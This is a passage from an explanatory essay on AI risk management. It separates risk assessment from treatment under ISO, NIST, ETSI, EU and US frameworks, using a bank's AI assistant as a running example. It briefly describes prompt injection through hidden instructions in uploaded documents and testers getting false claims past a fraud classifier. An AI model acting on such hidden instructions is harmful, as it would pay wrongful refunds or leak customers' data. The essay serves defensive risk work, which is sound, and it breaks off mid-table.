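The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), that delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and no specific incident prompted it. The release pause concerns models that Anthropic could otherwise have offered to the public.

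The pause fails the removal test because it examines no requests. If Anthropic had lifted it overnight, its existing models would have handled the next morning's requests as before. The pause still prevents more misuse of the withheld models by the public than any classifier could, but like a guard that blocks everything, it also prevents every legitimate use.

The classifiers could not have made this decision, because a misuse classifier scores one exchange at a time and cannot determine whether its own error rate is acceptable for a more capable model. People at Anthropic set a standard, compared the classifiers with it and found them inadequate. The pause is due to end when the classifiers are good enough.

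The obvious weakness is that Anthropic sets the standard, judges its own classifiers and can end the pause when it likes. Amodei proposes a law that would require all frontier AI companies to admit outside evaluators and give them roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would assess whether a company's risk controls are adequate and verify that the controls "operate as described" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These tasks are close to the auditor's questions about design and operation. Johnson reports that Anthropic has already admitted evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

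Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, supports the proposal. He also thinks the government should be able to block releases, but expects that contested judgement calls will be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment science. An evaluator could establish that a classifier stops 95% of a set of attacks, but somebody would still have to decide whether that is enough for a model that could help a user make a weapon.

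## How risk standards separate finding risks from treating them

Risk management standards separate risk assessment, which includes finding a risk and judging its size, from risk treatment, which changes the risk. An evaluator who finds that a classifier stops 95% of a set of attacks has assessed a risk without changing it, so the other 5% still get through. A bank that confuses the two may tell its directors that its AI assistant has become safer when the bank has only measured the risk.

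Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Its standard ISO 31000 applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. BSI published the British edition as *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018).

### From identification to treatment

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. It divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, which lead to treatment.

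Risk identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. The bank's staff might write that a fraudster could request a refund of a fee the bank never charged, and that the assistant could pay it. The standard advises organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the sources, so the bank should also list the free chatbots that employees use on their own phones.

Risk analysis examines how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, given the existing controls. In the earlier example, the bank's fraud classifier misses 5% of 400 false claims a month, each for £900, so the expected loss is £18,000 a month.

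Risk evaluation compares this result with criteria the organisation has set. If the directors have decided that the bank can bear £5,000 a month in refund fraud, £18,000 is too much. Evaluation can end without a new control. ISO 31000 lists five possible decisions: do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse the risk in more depth, maintain the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives.

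Risk treatment means choosing and carrying out measures to address a risk. If the bank requires an employee to approve every refund above £50 and the fraudsters switch to £50 claims, the expected loss falls to £1,000 a month, within the directors' limit.

In practice, organisations go through these steps repeatedly. ISO 31000 also makes checking part of treatment. It says the organisation should assess whether a treatment worked, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treat the risk further if it isn't.

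### Controls, treatment options and residual risk

ISO 31000 defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". Its notes state that controls include any process, policy, device or practice that does this, and that a control may not always have the intended effect. A fraud classifier that misses most of the fraud in a given month is therefore still a control.

A companion standard, ISO 31073, formally defines risk treatment as a "process to modify risk" and residual risk as the risk that remains afterwards. Both standards list the same seven treatment options. India adopted ISO 31073 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022).

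| Treatment option | What the bank could do |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity | Stop the assistant from paying refunds |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Raise the approval limit to £80, so that more customers get their money at once |
| Remove the source of the risk | Stop accepting uploaded documents, which may contain hidden instructions |
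| Change the likelihood | Block claims that the fraud classifier flags |
| Change the consequences | Require approval for refunds above £50 |
| Share the risk | Buy insurance, or have the supplier agree to pay part of any loss |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Accept an expected loss of £1,000 a month |

Taking more risk counts as treatment because ISO's definition of risk includes good effects as well as bad ones. "Mitigation" is narrower, because ISO 31073 gives it as one name for treatments that deal with negative consequences.

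Treatment can also create new risks. The approval rule delays honest customers with large claims, and the employee who reviews those claims may start approving them all by habit. The bank should analyse these effects along with the fraud it expects to prevent.

According to ISO 31073, residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified. The £1,000 is therefore only the part of the bank's residual risk that its staff have calculated. If nobody at the bank has thought of fraudsters uploading forged letters from branches, that risk is also residual, but the directors cannot knowingly accept it as they can the £1,000.

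### Two ISO standards for AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have jointly published two standards that apply this process to AI. The first is guidance, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 23894. It follows the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. For example, it recommends watching for changes in risk because some AI systems continue to learn while in use, and it notes that past experience with a new technology may be limited. It also notes that some other standards use "risk" only for possible harm, which often causes confusion.

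Clause 6.4.2 of ISO/IEC 23894 covers the identification of risks, with parts on assets, risk sources, events and outcomes, controls, and consequences. For the bank, the assets include customers' money and personal data. An uploaded statement is a possible source of risk, a wrongful refund is an event, the fraud classifier is an existing control, and the lost money is a consequence. Clause 6.5 covers treatment, from choosing among options to carrying out a plan.

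The other standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation directs its work with AI. India adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). It separates planning from operation:

| | Planning | Operation |
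|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Clause 6.1.2: define a process that identifies, analyses and evaluates AI risks | Clause 8.2: carry out assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes arise |
| Treatment | Clause 6.1.3: define a process for choosing treatments and the controls they need | Clause 8.3: carry out the treatment plan and verify that it works |

Suppose the bank assesses its assistant every December, and in June its supplier proposes to replace the underlying model. Clause 8.2 requires a new assessment in June if the change is significant. If that assessment finds a new risk that needs treatment, clause 8.3 requires the bank to put the risk through the treatment process. The clause also requires the bank to review any existing treatment that does not work and update the treatment plan.

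### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 reference controls under headings such as policies, data, suppliers and the system's life cycle. An organisation doesn't have to use all of them. Under clause 6.1.3, it chooses how to treat its risks, then determines which controls those treatments need. It compares these controls with Annex A to check that it hasn't left out any it needs, and adds its own controls where the annex is not enough.

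The bank will need to add controls of its own, because none of the 38 in Annex A mentions a filter, a spending limit or other software that examines live requests. Annex A does require the bank to decide when the system should record event logs, which must at least be whenever the system is in use. But an organisation could adopt every control in the annex and still let its assistant pay a £900 refund unchecked. The adequacy of its risk treatment would then depend on whether its risk assessment had identified wrongful refunds and led it to add a check.

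The organisation records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. The bank might include event logs from Annex A and add the fraud classifier and the approval rule. It might exclude the control on preparing data if it neither trains nor fine-tunes models.

The statement shows which controls the bank considers necessary, but an entry for the fraud classifier doesn't show how much fraud the classifier stops. Clause 6.1.3 also requires designated managers to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. A manager who signs should therefore know that the classifier misses 5% of false claims.

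### NIST's framework and crosswalks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides its AI Risk Management Framework into four functions. Govern covers building a culture of risk management. Map covers a system's context and the risks that arise in that context. Measure covers assessing, analysing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers prioritising and acting on them.

NIST has published crosswalks, tables that match the parts of its framework with clauses of other standards. The one for ISO/IEC 23894 places the steps as follows:

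| Step | Clause of ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST function |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying assets, sources, events and consequences | 6.4.2 | Map |
| Identifying controls | 6.4.2.5 | Measure |
| Analysis | 6.4.3 | Map and Measure |
| Evaluation | 6.4.4 | Measure |
| Treatment | 6.5 | Manage |

Most of identification falls under Map because an organisation needs to know how and where people will use a system before it can describe what might go wrong. Identifying controls probably falls under Measure because that function includes regular checks on whether existing controls work. It could also have gone under Map, where another item has organisations identify and document their internal risk controls, but it is part of assessment in either place.

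Treatment falls under Manage because that is the function in which an organisation acts on a risk. The responses the framework lists include mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk, which roughly match ISO's options. It also has organisations document negative residual risks for buyers and end users, so a supplier of fraud filters should tell the bank what kinds of fraud its product tends to miss.

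NIST's crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001, based on the final draft of that standard, separates assessment from treatment less clearly. It matches clause 6.1.3, on planning treatment, with items under Govern and Manage but none under Map or Measure, which fits the division. But it matches clause 6.1.2, on assessment, with items under all four functions, including Manage, probably because managers use assessment results to decide which risks to treat first. It also matches clause 8.3, on carrying out treatment, with an item under Map about the potential costs of errors and with nothing under Manage. These crosswalks help readers find related passages, but readers should not rely on them to decide what kind of activity a clause describes.

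### Why "risk identification control" is loose usage

ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's crosswalks have no category called "risk identification control", although people sometimes use the term for red-teaming or threat modelling. Identification and treatment are steps in a process, whereas a control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. The same control can come up at several steps. For example, the bank's staff choose a fraud classifier during treatment, record it as an existing control during the next identification, and estimate its effect during analysis.

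Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists impact assessment, testing and event logs as controls. These activities find or record problems, so "risk identification control" might seem a fair description. They can also meet the wide definition of a control. For example, a bank that has to assess every new AI system before launch will probably release fewer harmful ones, because people tend to repair the faults they find.

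Annex A groups its controls by topic and doesn't separate those that identify risks from those that treat them. Its impact assessment control, for example, requires the organisation to look for risks. Calling such an activity just a "control" causes trouble in a risk register, the list in which an organisation records its risks and what it is doing about them. Anyone who sees red-teaming listed as a control may assume that it has already reduced the risk.

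### Other meanings of assessment and control

A European standard from ETSI includes mitigation in risk assessment, which it defines as "identifying, analysing and mitigating potential threats" to an AI system's security or functionality. It similarly defines threat modelling as a process to identify and address threats. In ISO's vocabulary, mitigating and addressing a threat would be treatment.

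This difference matters when a bank compares two suppliers that both say they have completed a risk assessment of their assistants. A supplier that follows ETSI's definition should have mitigated the threats it found. One that follows ISO's may have a complete list of serious threats and no protection against any of them, so the bank should ask both suppliers what they changed in response to their assessments.

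Even ISO/IEC 42001 is not entirely consistent about whether an impact assessment includes treatment. Clause 6.1.4 requires an AI system impact assessment to determine the potential consequences for people and societies, and the organisation must then consider the results in its risk assessment. But the standard defines an impact assessment as a process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts, and its guidance lists treatment among the elements an assessment can include. A bank can therefore put mitigation measures in an impact assessment report, but it should label them as treatment so that readers can tell which ones it has carried out.

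The draft *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* uses "control" even more widely. It sorts mitigations into four groups of controls: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. It lists audits, red-teaming and bug bounties as operational process controls, and assessments of a system's effects on society as governance controls. It puts input and output filters in the technical group.

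This arrangement is useful for finding out what an organisation does about AI risk, since a developer that never tests its system is unlikely to repair it. It is a poor basis for counting the measures that protect a user. A supplier with five testing programmes and no filter would be counted as having five controls, while a supplier with one well-tested filter and no other programme would be counted as having one, or none if the count excluded filters. These totals don't measure how likely each supplier's assistant is to reveal a customer's card number.

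### Ten measures sorted

The following table uses ISO's meanings and sorts each measure by what it does directly. The third column shows which measures are also runtime controls.

| Measure at the bank | Step it belongs to | Runtime control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Identification and some analysis | No | Staff work out how someone could attack the assistant, which stays as it was. |
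| Impact assessment | Identification, analysis and evaluation | No | Staff work out whom the assistant could harm and how badly. Any change they then make is treatment. |
| Red-teaming | Identification and analysis | No | Testers find weaknesses, which remain until engineers repair them. |
| Logging | Monitoring, with evidence for identification | No | A record of a refund doesn't stop the refund. |
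| Input filter set to block | Treatment: likelihood | Yes | Fewer forbidden requests reach the model. |
| Output filter that masks card numbers | Treatment: likelihood | Yes | Fewer card numbers reach people who should not have them. |
| Refund limit of £50 without approval | Treatment: consequences | Yes | A false claim can cost the bank at most £50 unless an employee approves it. |
| Ban on outside chatbots | Treatment: likelihood | No | Fewer employees paste customers' details into them. |
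| Withdrawal of the refund tool | Treatment: avoidance | No | The assistant can no longer pay refunds, so there are none to check. |
| Insurance against fraud | Treatment: sharing | No | The insurer pays part of the loss, but fraudsters succeed as often as before. |

The last six measures all treat a risk, but only the two filters and the refund limit examine live requests. The ban on outside chatbots applies where no filter runs, but the bank should not list it as protection against prompt injection, because hidden text in a customer's document is just as dangerous when employees follow the ban.

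The insurance row is the most likely to mislead because ISO 31000 defines risk in relation to the organisation's own objectives. If the assistant reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, insurance may cover the bank's legal costs, but it doesn't make the customer safer. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves, so insurance alone would leave the risk to the customer untreated.

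Insurance may also protect the bank less than it expects. ISO 31073 notes that the extent of risk sharing can depend on how clear and reliable the arrangement is. If the policy excludes payments that software makes without human approval, the bank will bear the whole cost of every wrongful refund of £50 or less.

### Measures that serve more than one step

The table sorts measures by use, and the same software can have several uses. Suppose the bank installs a classifier that looks for hidden instructions in uploaded documents. In the first month, it checks 100,000 documents and flags 500, but passes every document to the model. Employees read the flagged documents and find that 200 contain hidden instructions and 300 are harmless.

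During that month, the classifier helps the bank with identification and analysis. The bank learns that people are attacking the assistant and roughly how often, but the model still receives all 200 malicious documents. To estimate how many attacks the classifier missed, employees would also have to read a sample of the other 99,500 documents.

The bank then changes one setting so that the application blocks every flagged document. The classifier's weights and threshold stay the same, but it is now a runtime control and part of risk treatment. If the next month's documents are similar, it will block 200 attacks and 300 harmless documents. Anthropic ran its two-stage system on live traffic for a month without blocking, which was also assessment because the flags did not change any answer.

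A control can also help people discover a risk they hadn't considered. Suppose the output filter usually masks about five card numbers a day, but one day it masks 300. An analyst reads the logs and finds that a software update made the search tool retrieve other customers' documents. The filter doesn't mask names or addresses, so the assistant may have revealed some from those documents.

Masking the 300 numbers treated a risk the bank already knew about. The analyst identified a new risk, and repairing the search tool would treat it. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that organisations consider previously unknown risks as part of continual improvement, which they can do only if somebody reads the logs. The bank could also program the application to switch off the search tool whenever the filter masks more than 20 numbers in an hour. This new runtime control would work at night, when no analyst is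 reading the logs.

A third kind of confusion comes from the part of ISO/IEC 23894 headed "Identification of controls". When the bank's staff record an existing fraud classifier there, they are assessing risk, but the classifier itself is still a treatment that the bank adopted earlier. Staff need the record because they must know which controls are already working to calculate the present level of risk.

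They can easily count such a control twice. The classifier reduces the bank's expected monthly loss from £360,000 (400 false claims of £900 each) to £18,000. If a manager starts from £18,000, lists the classifier again as a planned treatment and deducts another 95%, the register will show an expected loss of only £900. The bank will then appear to have met the directors' £5,000 limit, although it has added no new control.

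### Reporting red-teaming as if it had reduced risk

A more common error is to enter "red-teaming completed" in a risk register as a mitigation and then lower the risk rating. Suppose the bank has not yet adopted the approval rule and hires testers to attack its fraud classifier. The testers submit 200 false claims and get 40 past it, a miss rate of 20% instead of the 5% the bank had assumed. If real fraudsters do equally well, the expected loss is

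400 × 0.20 × £900 = £72,000 a month.

The test quadrupled the bank's estimate of the risk but did not change the risk itself. If the bank now lowers the rating in its risk register because it ran the test, it will record a lower risk when the evidence supports a higher estimate.

Engineers then retrain the classifier, and new testers get only 10 of 200 fresh claims past it. The claims need to be fresh because the classifier may have learned to recognise the original 40 without getting better at detecting fraud in general. A useful register would record each event separately:

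| Event | Expected monthly loss on record |
|---|---|
| The bank assumes that the classifier misses 5% of false claims | £18,000 |
| Testers get 40 of 200 claims past it | £72,000 |
| Engineers retrain it | £72,000, until someone tests the new version |
| New testers get 10 of 200 fresh claims past it | £18,000 |

Retraining removed about three quarters of the expected loss. Comparing only the first and last rows would hide this reduction because the original estimate was wrong. The final test is part of the treatment step in ISO 31000 because it confirmed the effect of the retraining, but it did not reduce the loss any further. The remaining £18,000 is still above the directors' limit, so the bank also needs the approval rule.

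One can reasonably argue that red-teaming reduces risk by itself. ISO defines risk as an effect of uncertainty, and ISO 31073 describes uncertainty as a lack of information. Testing gives the bank information, so it reduces uncertainty and, on a literal reading of these definitions, might also modify the risk.

The rest of the standards don't support this reading well. ISO 31000 lists further analysis and considering treatment as separate decisions that can follow an evaluation. It also notes that people usually express risk in terms of sources, events, consequences and likelihood. The testers' report doesn't change how often fraudsters succeed or how much they take. Better information can help the bank set aside enough money for the losses, but setting it aside is a further decision.

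The same applies when red-teaming leads the bank to cancel a launch. Cancelling avoids the risk, and the bank should credit that decision in its register. The directors might never have cancelled without the test, which is a good reason to pay for red-teaming. But if they read the report and launch anyway, customers face the same risk as they would have without the test.

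## What control catalogues and laws require at runtime

A control catalogue is a standard list of measures an organisation can choose from to treat a risk. Laws and supervisors can make some of these measures compulsory, but few catalogues or laws require software that checks live requests. Most require an organisation to assess its risks and choose suitable measures. Some require only that it publish its plans and report serious incidents. A bank could follow several of these texts and still run an assistant that pays a £900 refund without any check.

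### The labels in ISO/IEC 27002

ISO/IEC 27002 is the international catalogue of information security controls. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls and labels each by type and function, among other attributes. The type is preventive if the control keeps a security incident from happening, detective if it acts when one occurs, and corrective if it acts afterwards. The five functions are identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, and a control can have more than one.

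| Control in ISO/IEC 27002 | Type | Function | Runtime control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies for information security | Preventive | Identify | No |
| Staff awareness and training | Preventive | Protect | No |
| Information access restriction | Preventive | Protect | Yes, if software checks each attempt |
| Data leakage prevention | Preventive, detective | Protect, detect | Yes, if it can block |
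| Logging | Detective | Detect | No |
| Information backup | Corrective | Recover | No |

These labels do not distinguish runtime controls from other controls. Staff training and access restriction have the same type and function, but only access restriction can stop a particular refund. The "identify" function also covers more than risk identification, since it includes written security policies. This may be one reason people speak loosely of "risk identification controls".

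A control's type also depends on which incident the labeller has in mind. Suppose a bank's faulty search tool retrieves another customer's statement, and an output filter masks the card number in it. The filter prevents a disclosure, but it only detects the faulty retrieval, which has already happened. *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, an entry in FINOS's AI catalogue for the finance industry, gives input and output filtering the code AIR-PREV-003, where PREV stands for preventive. That code would not fit a filter set to flag items without blocking them.

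### The families in NIST SP 800-53

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, groups controls into 20 families by subject. The three most relevant here are risk assessment (RA), access control (AC), and system and information integrity (SI).

| Control | What it involves | Runtime control? |
|---|---|---|
| RA-3, risk assessment | Staff identify threats and weaknesses and estimate the likelihood and size of the harm | No |
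| RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Staff scan for weaknesses and repair the genuine ones within a set time | No |
| SI-10, information input validation | Software checks that inputs are valid | Yes |
| SI-15, information output filtering | Software checks that outputs match the expected content | Yes |
| AC-3, access enforcement | Software permits only authorised access to data and functions | Yes |
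| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Software permits only authorised movements of data | Yes |
| AC-25, reference monitor | A component that meets Anderson's three requirements enforces the access rules | Yes |

A control family can contain both documents and mechanisms. Each family opens with a control called "Policy and Procedures". In the access control family, that control, AC-1, is a document, while AC-3 is software. The risk assessment family also includes some risk treatment, because RA-5 covers repairing weaknesses as well as finding them. If a supplier says it has adopted RA-5, the bank should ask which weaknesses the supplier found and which it repaired.

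NIST designed SI-15, "information output filtering", for conventional software, not to check what an AI assistant writes. The control requires output that is "consistent with the expected content", wording that SPARTA's *SI-15* reproduces in a catalogue of threats to spacecraft. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-15 Mappings* explains that some attacks on databases produce unexpected results. The filter should detect the extra content, prevent it from being displayed and alert the monitoring tools.

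A bank can specify that a balance enquiry should return one amount for one account, but it cannot define the expected content of a conversation with its AI assistant so precisely. It could still apply SI-15 to parts of an answer, for example by requiring that every fee match the price list and that no full card number appear. A ban on investment recommendations fits the control poorly, because enforcing it would require software to interpret what a sentence means. SI-15 also lets the organisation choose which programs to check, so the bank could name its payroll software and leave out the assistant.

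NIST's AC-4 control lists 32 enhancements, many of them about filters. The enhancements include human review, records of filter actions, and redundant or independent filters.

Two enhancements to another control, boundary protection (SC-7), affect the bank's choices. One is "fail secure", which NIST describes as ensuring that the failure of a boundary device, such as an application gateway, does not permit unauthorised releases of information. A bank that adopts this enhancement must make the gateway that masks card numbers fail closed, even if failing open would have a lower expected cost.

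The other enhancement withholds feedback from senders whose messages fail a format check, so that attackers learn less from each refusal. But an honest customer needs to know why her refund request failed, so the bank could tell her which field to correct without revealing its fraud classifier's score.

US federal agencies normally start from one of three baseline sets of controls, for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. AC-3 is in all three baselines, SI-10 and AC-4 are in the moderate and high ones, and SI-15 and AC-25 are in none. An agency with a moderate-impact system therefore has to validate inputs unless it can justify omitting SI-10, but it has to filter outputs only if it chooses to add SI-15.

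### Two meanings of "SI"

Since autumn 2026, US federal bodies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", as an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires. The new term covers everything the old one did, so its use does not mean that a system exceeds human intelligence.

The change makes SP 800-53 easier to misread. The "SI" in SI-10 and SI-15 stands for system and information integrity, and both controls apply to any software. In a document about securing "SI systems", a reader could easily think NIST wrote SI-15 for AI.

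### Security documents written for AI

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay selects controls from the catalogue for one kind of system, adds guidance and fills in some of the values the controls leave blank. The project's page, called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) since NIST renamed it on 20 October, lists five planned uses, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

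The overlays are unfinished. In January 2026, NIST published an outline of the one for predictive AI, which includes systems that forecast machine failures or score job applicants. The outline covers 11 example controls and changes none of their requirements. It only adds explanation to ten of them, and for the other, RA-5, it also proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses.

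SI-10, SI-15 and AC-3 are on a longer list of controls that NIST may add, while AC-4 and AC-25 are on neither list. The bank's assistant would fall under later volumes on generative AI and agents. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

The outline recommends that software parse inputs for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable for a system that accepts a few fixed fields, but it would be unreliable for a language model. As David C argued, a language model does not separate instructions from data, so a parser cannot reliably find an instruction hidden in a letter.

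An enhancement to SI-10 on the longer list, which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, would probably help the bank more. The bank could accept only statements that it issued and that match its records. Customers could then no longer submit letters or invoices through the assistant, so an employee would have to handle those.

ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October, covers security threats to AI systems. It contains information but no requirements. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard describes at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning, in which someone plants false material in a model's training data. It has about a page on each threat, explaining what it is, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. It also covers how mitigations interact, which should help organisations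 that use several layers of them.

ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for focusing on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents. It also notes that the standard covers threats to an AI system's owner, not harm that people do to others with AI. A bank that relied on the standard alone would prepare for hidden instructions in a customer's statement, but it might overlook an assistant that misreads an honest statement, or a fraudster who uses another company's model to write to the bank's customers.

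### ETSI's requirements

ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, sets requirements. It developed from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code that the government intended as the basis for an international standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. Organisations can still choose whether to follow it unless a contract or law requires them to.

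In the wording of ETSI, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Four passages bear most directly on runtime controls:

| Subject | ETSI's wording | Effect on live requests |
|---|---|---|
| Input sanitisation | Organisations "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs when designing the model" | Probably none, because the duty applies during design |
| Permissions | Permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed" | The assistant cannot use systems that it does not need |
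| Interface limits | Developers "shall apply controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API" | Developers need some control, such as a cap on requests |
| Remaining risk | "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls | None |

A supplier could probably meet ETSI's sanitisation requirement by cleaning its training data, without filtering live prompts. The requirement is easy to misread because ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data or inputs, including removing malicious content, which could also describe a prompt filter. But the duty applies "when designing the model", and developers have to repeat the work when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which would be unnecessary for a filter that already runs on every prompt.

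ETSI comes closer to requiring a runtime control in its passage on application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model. It gives a limit on the rate of access as an example of a suitable control.

No provision mentions a filter on live outputs. ETSI recommends that developers evaluate outputs, for instance to check that users cannot reconstruct the training data, but this is testing rather than filtering at runtime. It also recommends that developers document guardrails, which does not require them to have any.

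More general provisions could still lead the bank to add a filter, because they require system operators to apply controls to the risks they identify, taking into account cost and how much risk they will accept. If the bank finds that its assistant might reveal card numbers, it could add an output filter or remove the numbers from documents before the model receives them. Removing the numbers would protect customers better if the assistant never needs them.

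When human oversight is a risk control, ETSI also requires developers or operators to design, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. A bank that relies on employees to approve refunds should therefore test whether its approval screen helps them recognise requests they should reject.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Act as relatively vague about how to do this. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance.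 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, separates finding risks from treating them. A company first identifies the systemic risks from its model, analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it implements mitigations and goes back to the first step. It may not proceed with the model until the risks are acceptable.

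The Code lists "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as one of eight examples of safety mitigations. Others include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and limiting who can use it. Companies may choose among these or use something else, but their mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". A company could therefore comply without a filter if other measures made the risks acceptable, and a filter that testers easily defeat might not be enough to comply.

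When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including the possibility that someone gets past its mitigations. It must also report its mitigations and their limitations to the Commission's AI Office. This report should include the kinds of request that a filter handles badly, so it could be quite informative about runtime controls.

The main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that companies cannot easily relax their criteria just before a release, because the Code makes them define the criteria in advance, but a company could choose lenient criteria from the start. The public may also find it hard to judge the criteria, since companies only have to publish summaries, and only under limited conditions.

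The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

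These powers could make a runtime control compulsory in a particular case. If the Commission found that a model's safeguards against weapons requests were too weak, the company might have to improve its classifiers to keep selling the model in the EU. The Code's safety chapter does not apply to a bank that builds an assistant on that model, so it does not require the bank to add a check on refunds.

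### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for large developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

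Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as a first for a US state. An auditor might well find that a misuse classifier had been failing for months.

None of these duties requires a developer to filter requests or answers, but a developer can create such a duty for itself. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a large developer commits in its framework to checking every request for help with biological weapons with a classifier, it violates the law by switching the classifier off, even though the law does not mention classifiers.

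The law gives cautious developers a reason to write vaguely, because a developer that promises only "appropriate safeguards" keeps more freedom. This incentive would be weaker if regulators or customers compared frameworks and asked about missing details.

A developer can use one document for both SB 53 and the EU Code. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template safety framework that marks which parts come from each. The template's description of risk management covers the Code's commitments on assessment and mitigation, so a developer that follows the template should describe its safeguards as well as its tests.

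SB 53 also concerns much larger harms than a wrongful refund or a leaked card number. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Protection for the bank's customers therefore has to come from banking, consumer and data protection law.

### Guidance for US bank examiners

The framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), comes closest to the bank's own concerns. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the US, issued the framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in areas such as payments, fraud detection and customer service.

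The framework has 16 components grouped under six pillars, which are purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The control pillar covers preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions, and the assurance pillar covers evidence that controls continue to work. A check on refunds would come under control, and an audit of that check under assurance.

The OCC says controls could be stronger where an agent's failure or misuse would have worse consequences, even if the technology is simple. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By this reasoning, the bank's refund tool needs stricter controls than its answers about opening hours, even though the same model handles both.

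Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two kinds of human control in the framework: a person in the loop approves an action before the system carries it out, and a person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. The bank's £50 rule puts an employee in the loop. An employee watching payments on a screen would be on the loop, and might not notice a £900 refund until the money had gone.

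The framework does not require banks to adopt either arrangement. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

It may still influence banks, because examiners can ask about anything in it. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that in routine examinations, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were already asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches, which let staff shut a system down quickly. A bank without a kill switch might well build one before its next examination.

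More formal guidance may follow. The OCC (2026) announced that US bank regulators planned to request information on how banks manage the risks of models, including generative AI and agents.

### The requirements compared

The table shows whether each text requires a runtime control, offers one as an option, or requires only paperwork and inspection.

| Text | Who uses it | Runtime control | Document, report or audit |
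|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27002 | Any organisation | Optional | Optional |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and others by choice | Access enforcement in every baseline; output filtering optional | Policies and assessments in every baseline |
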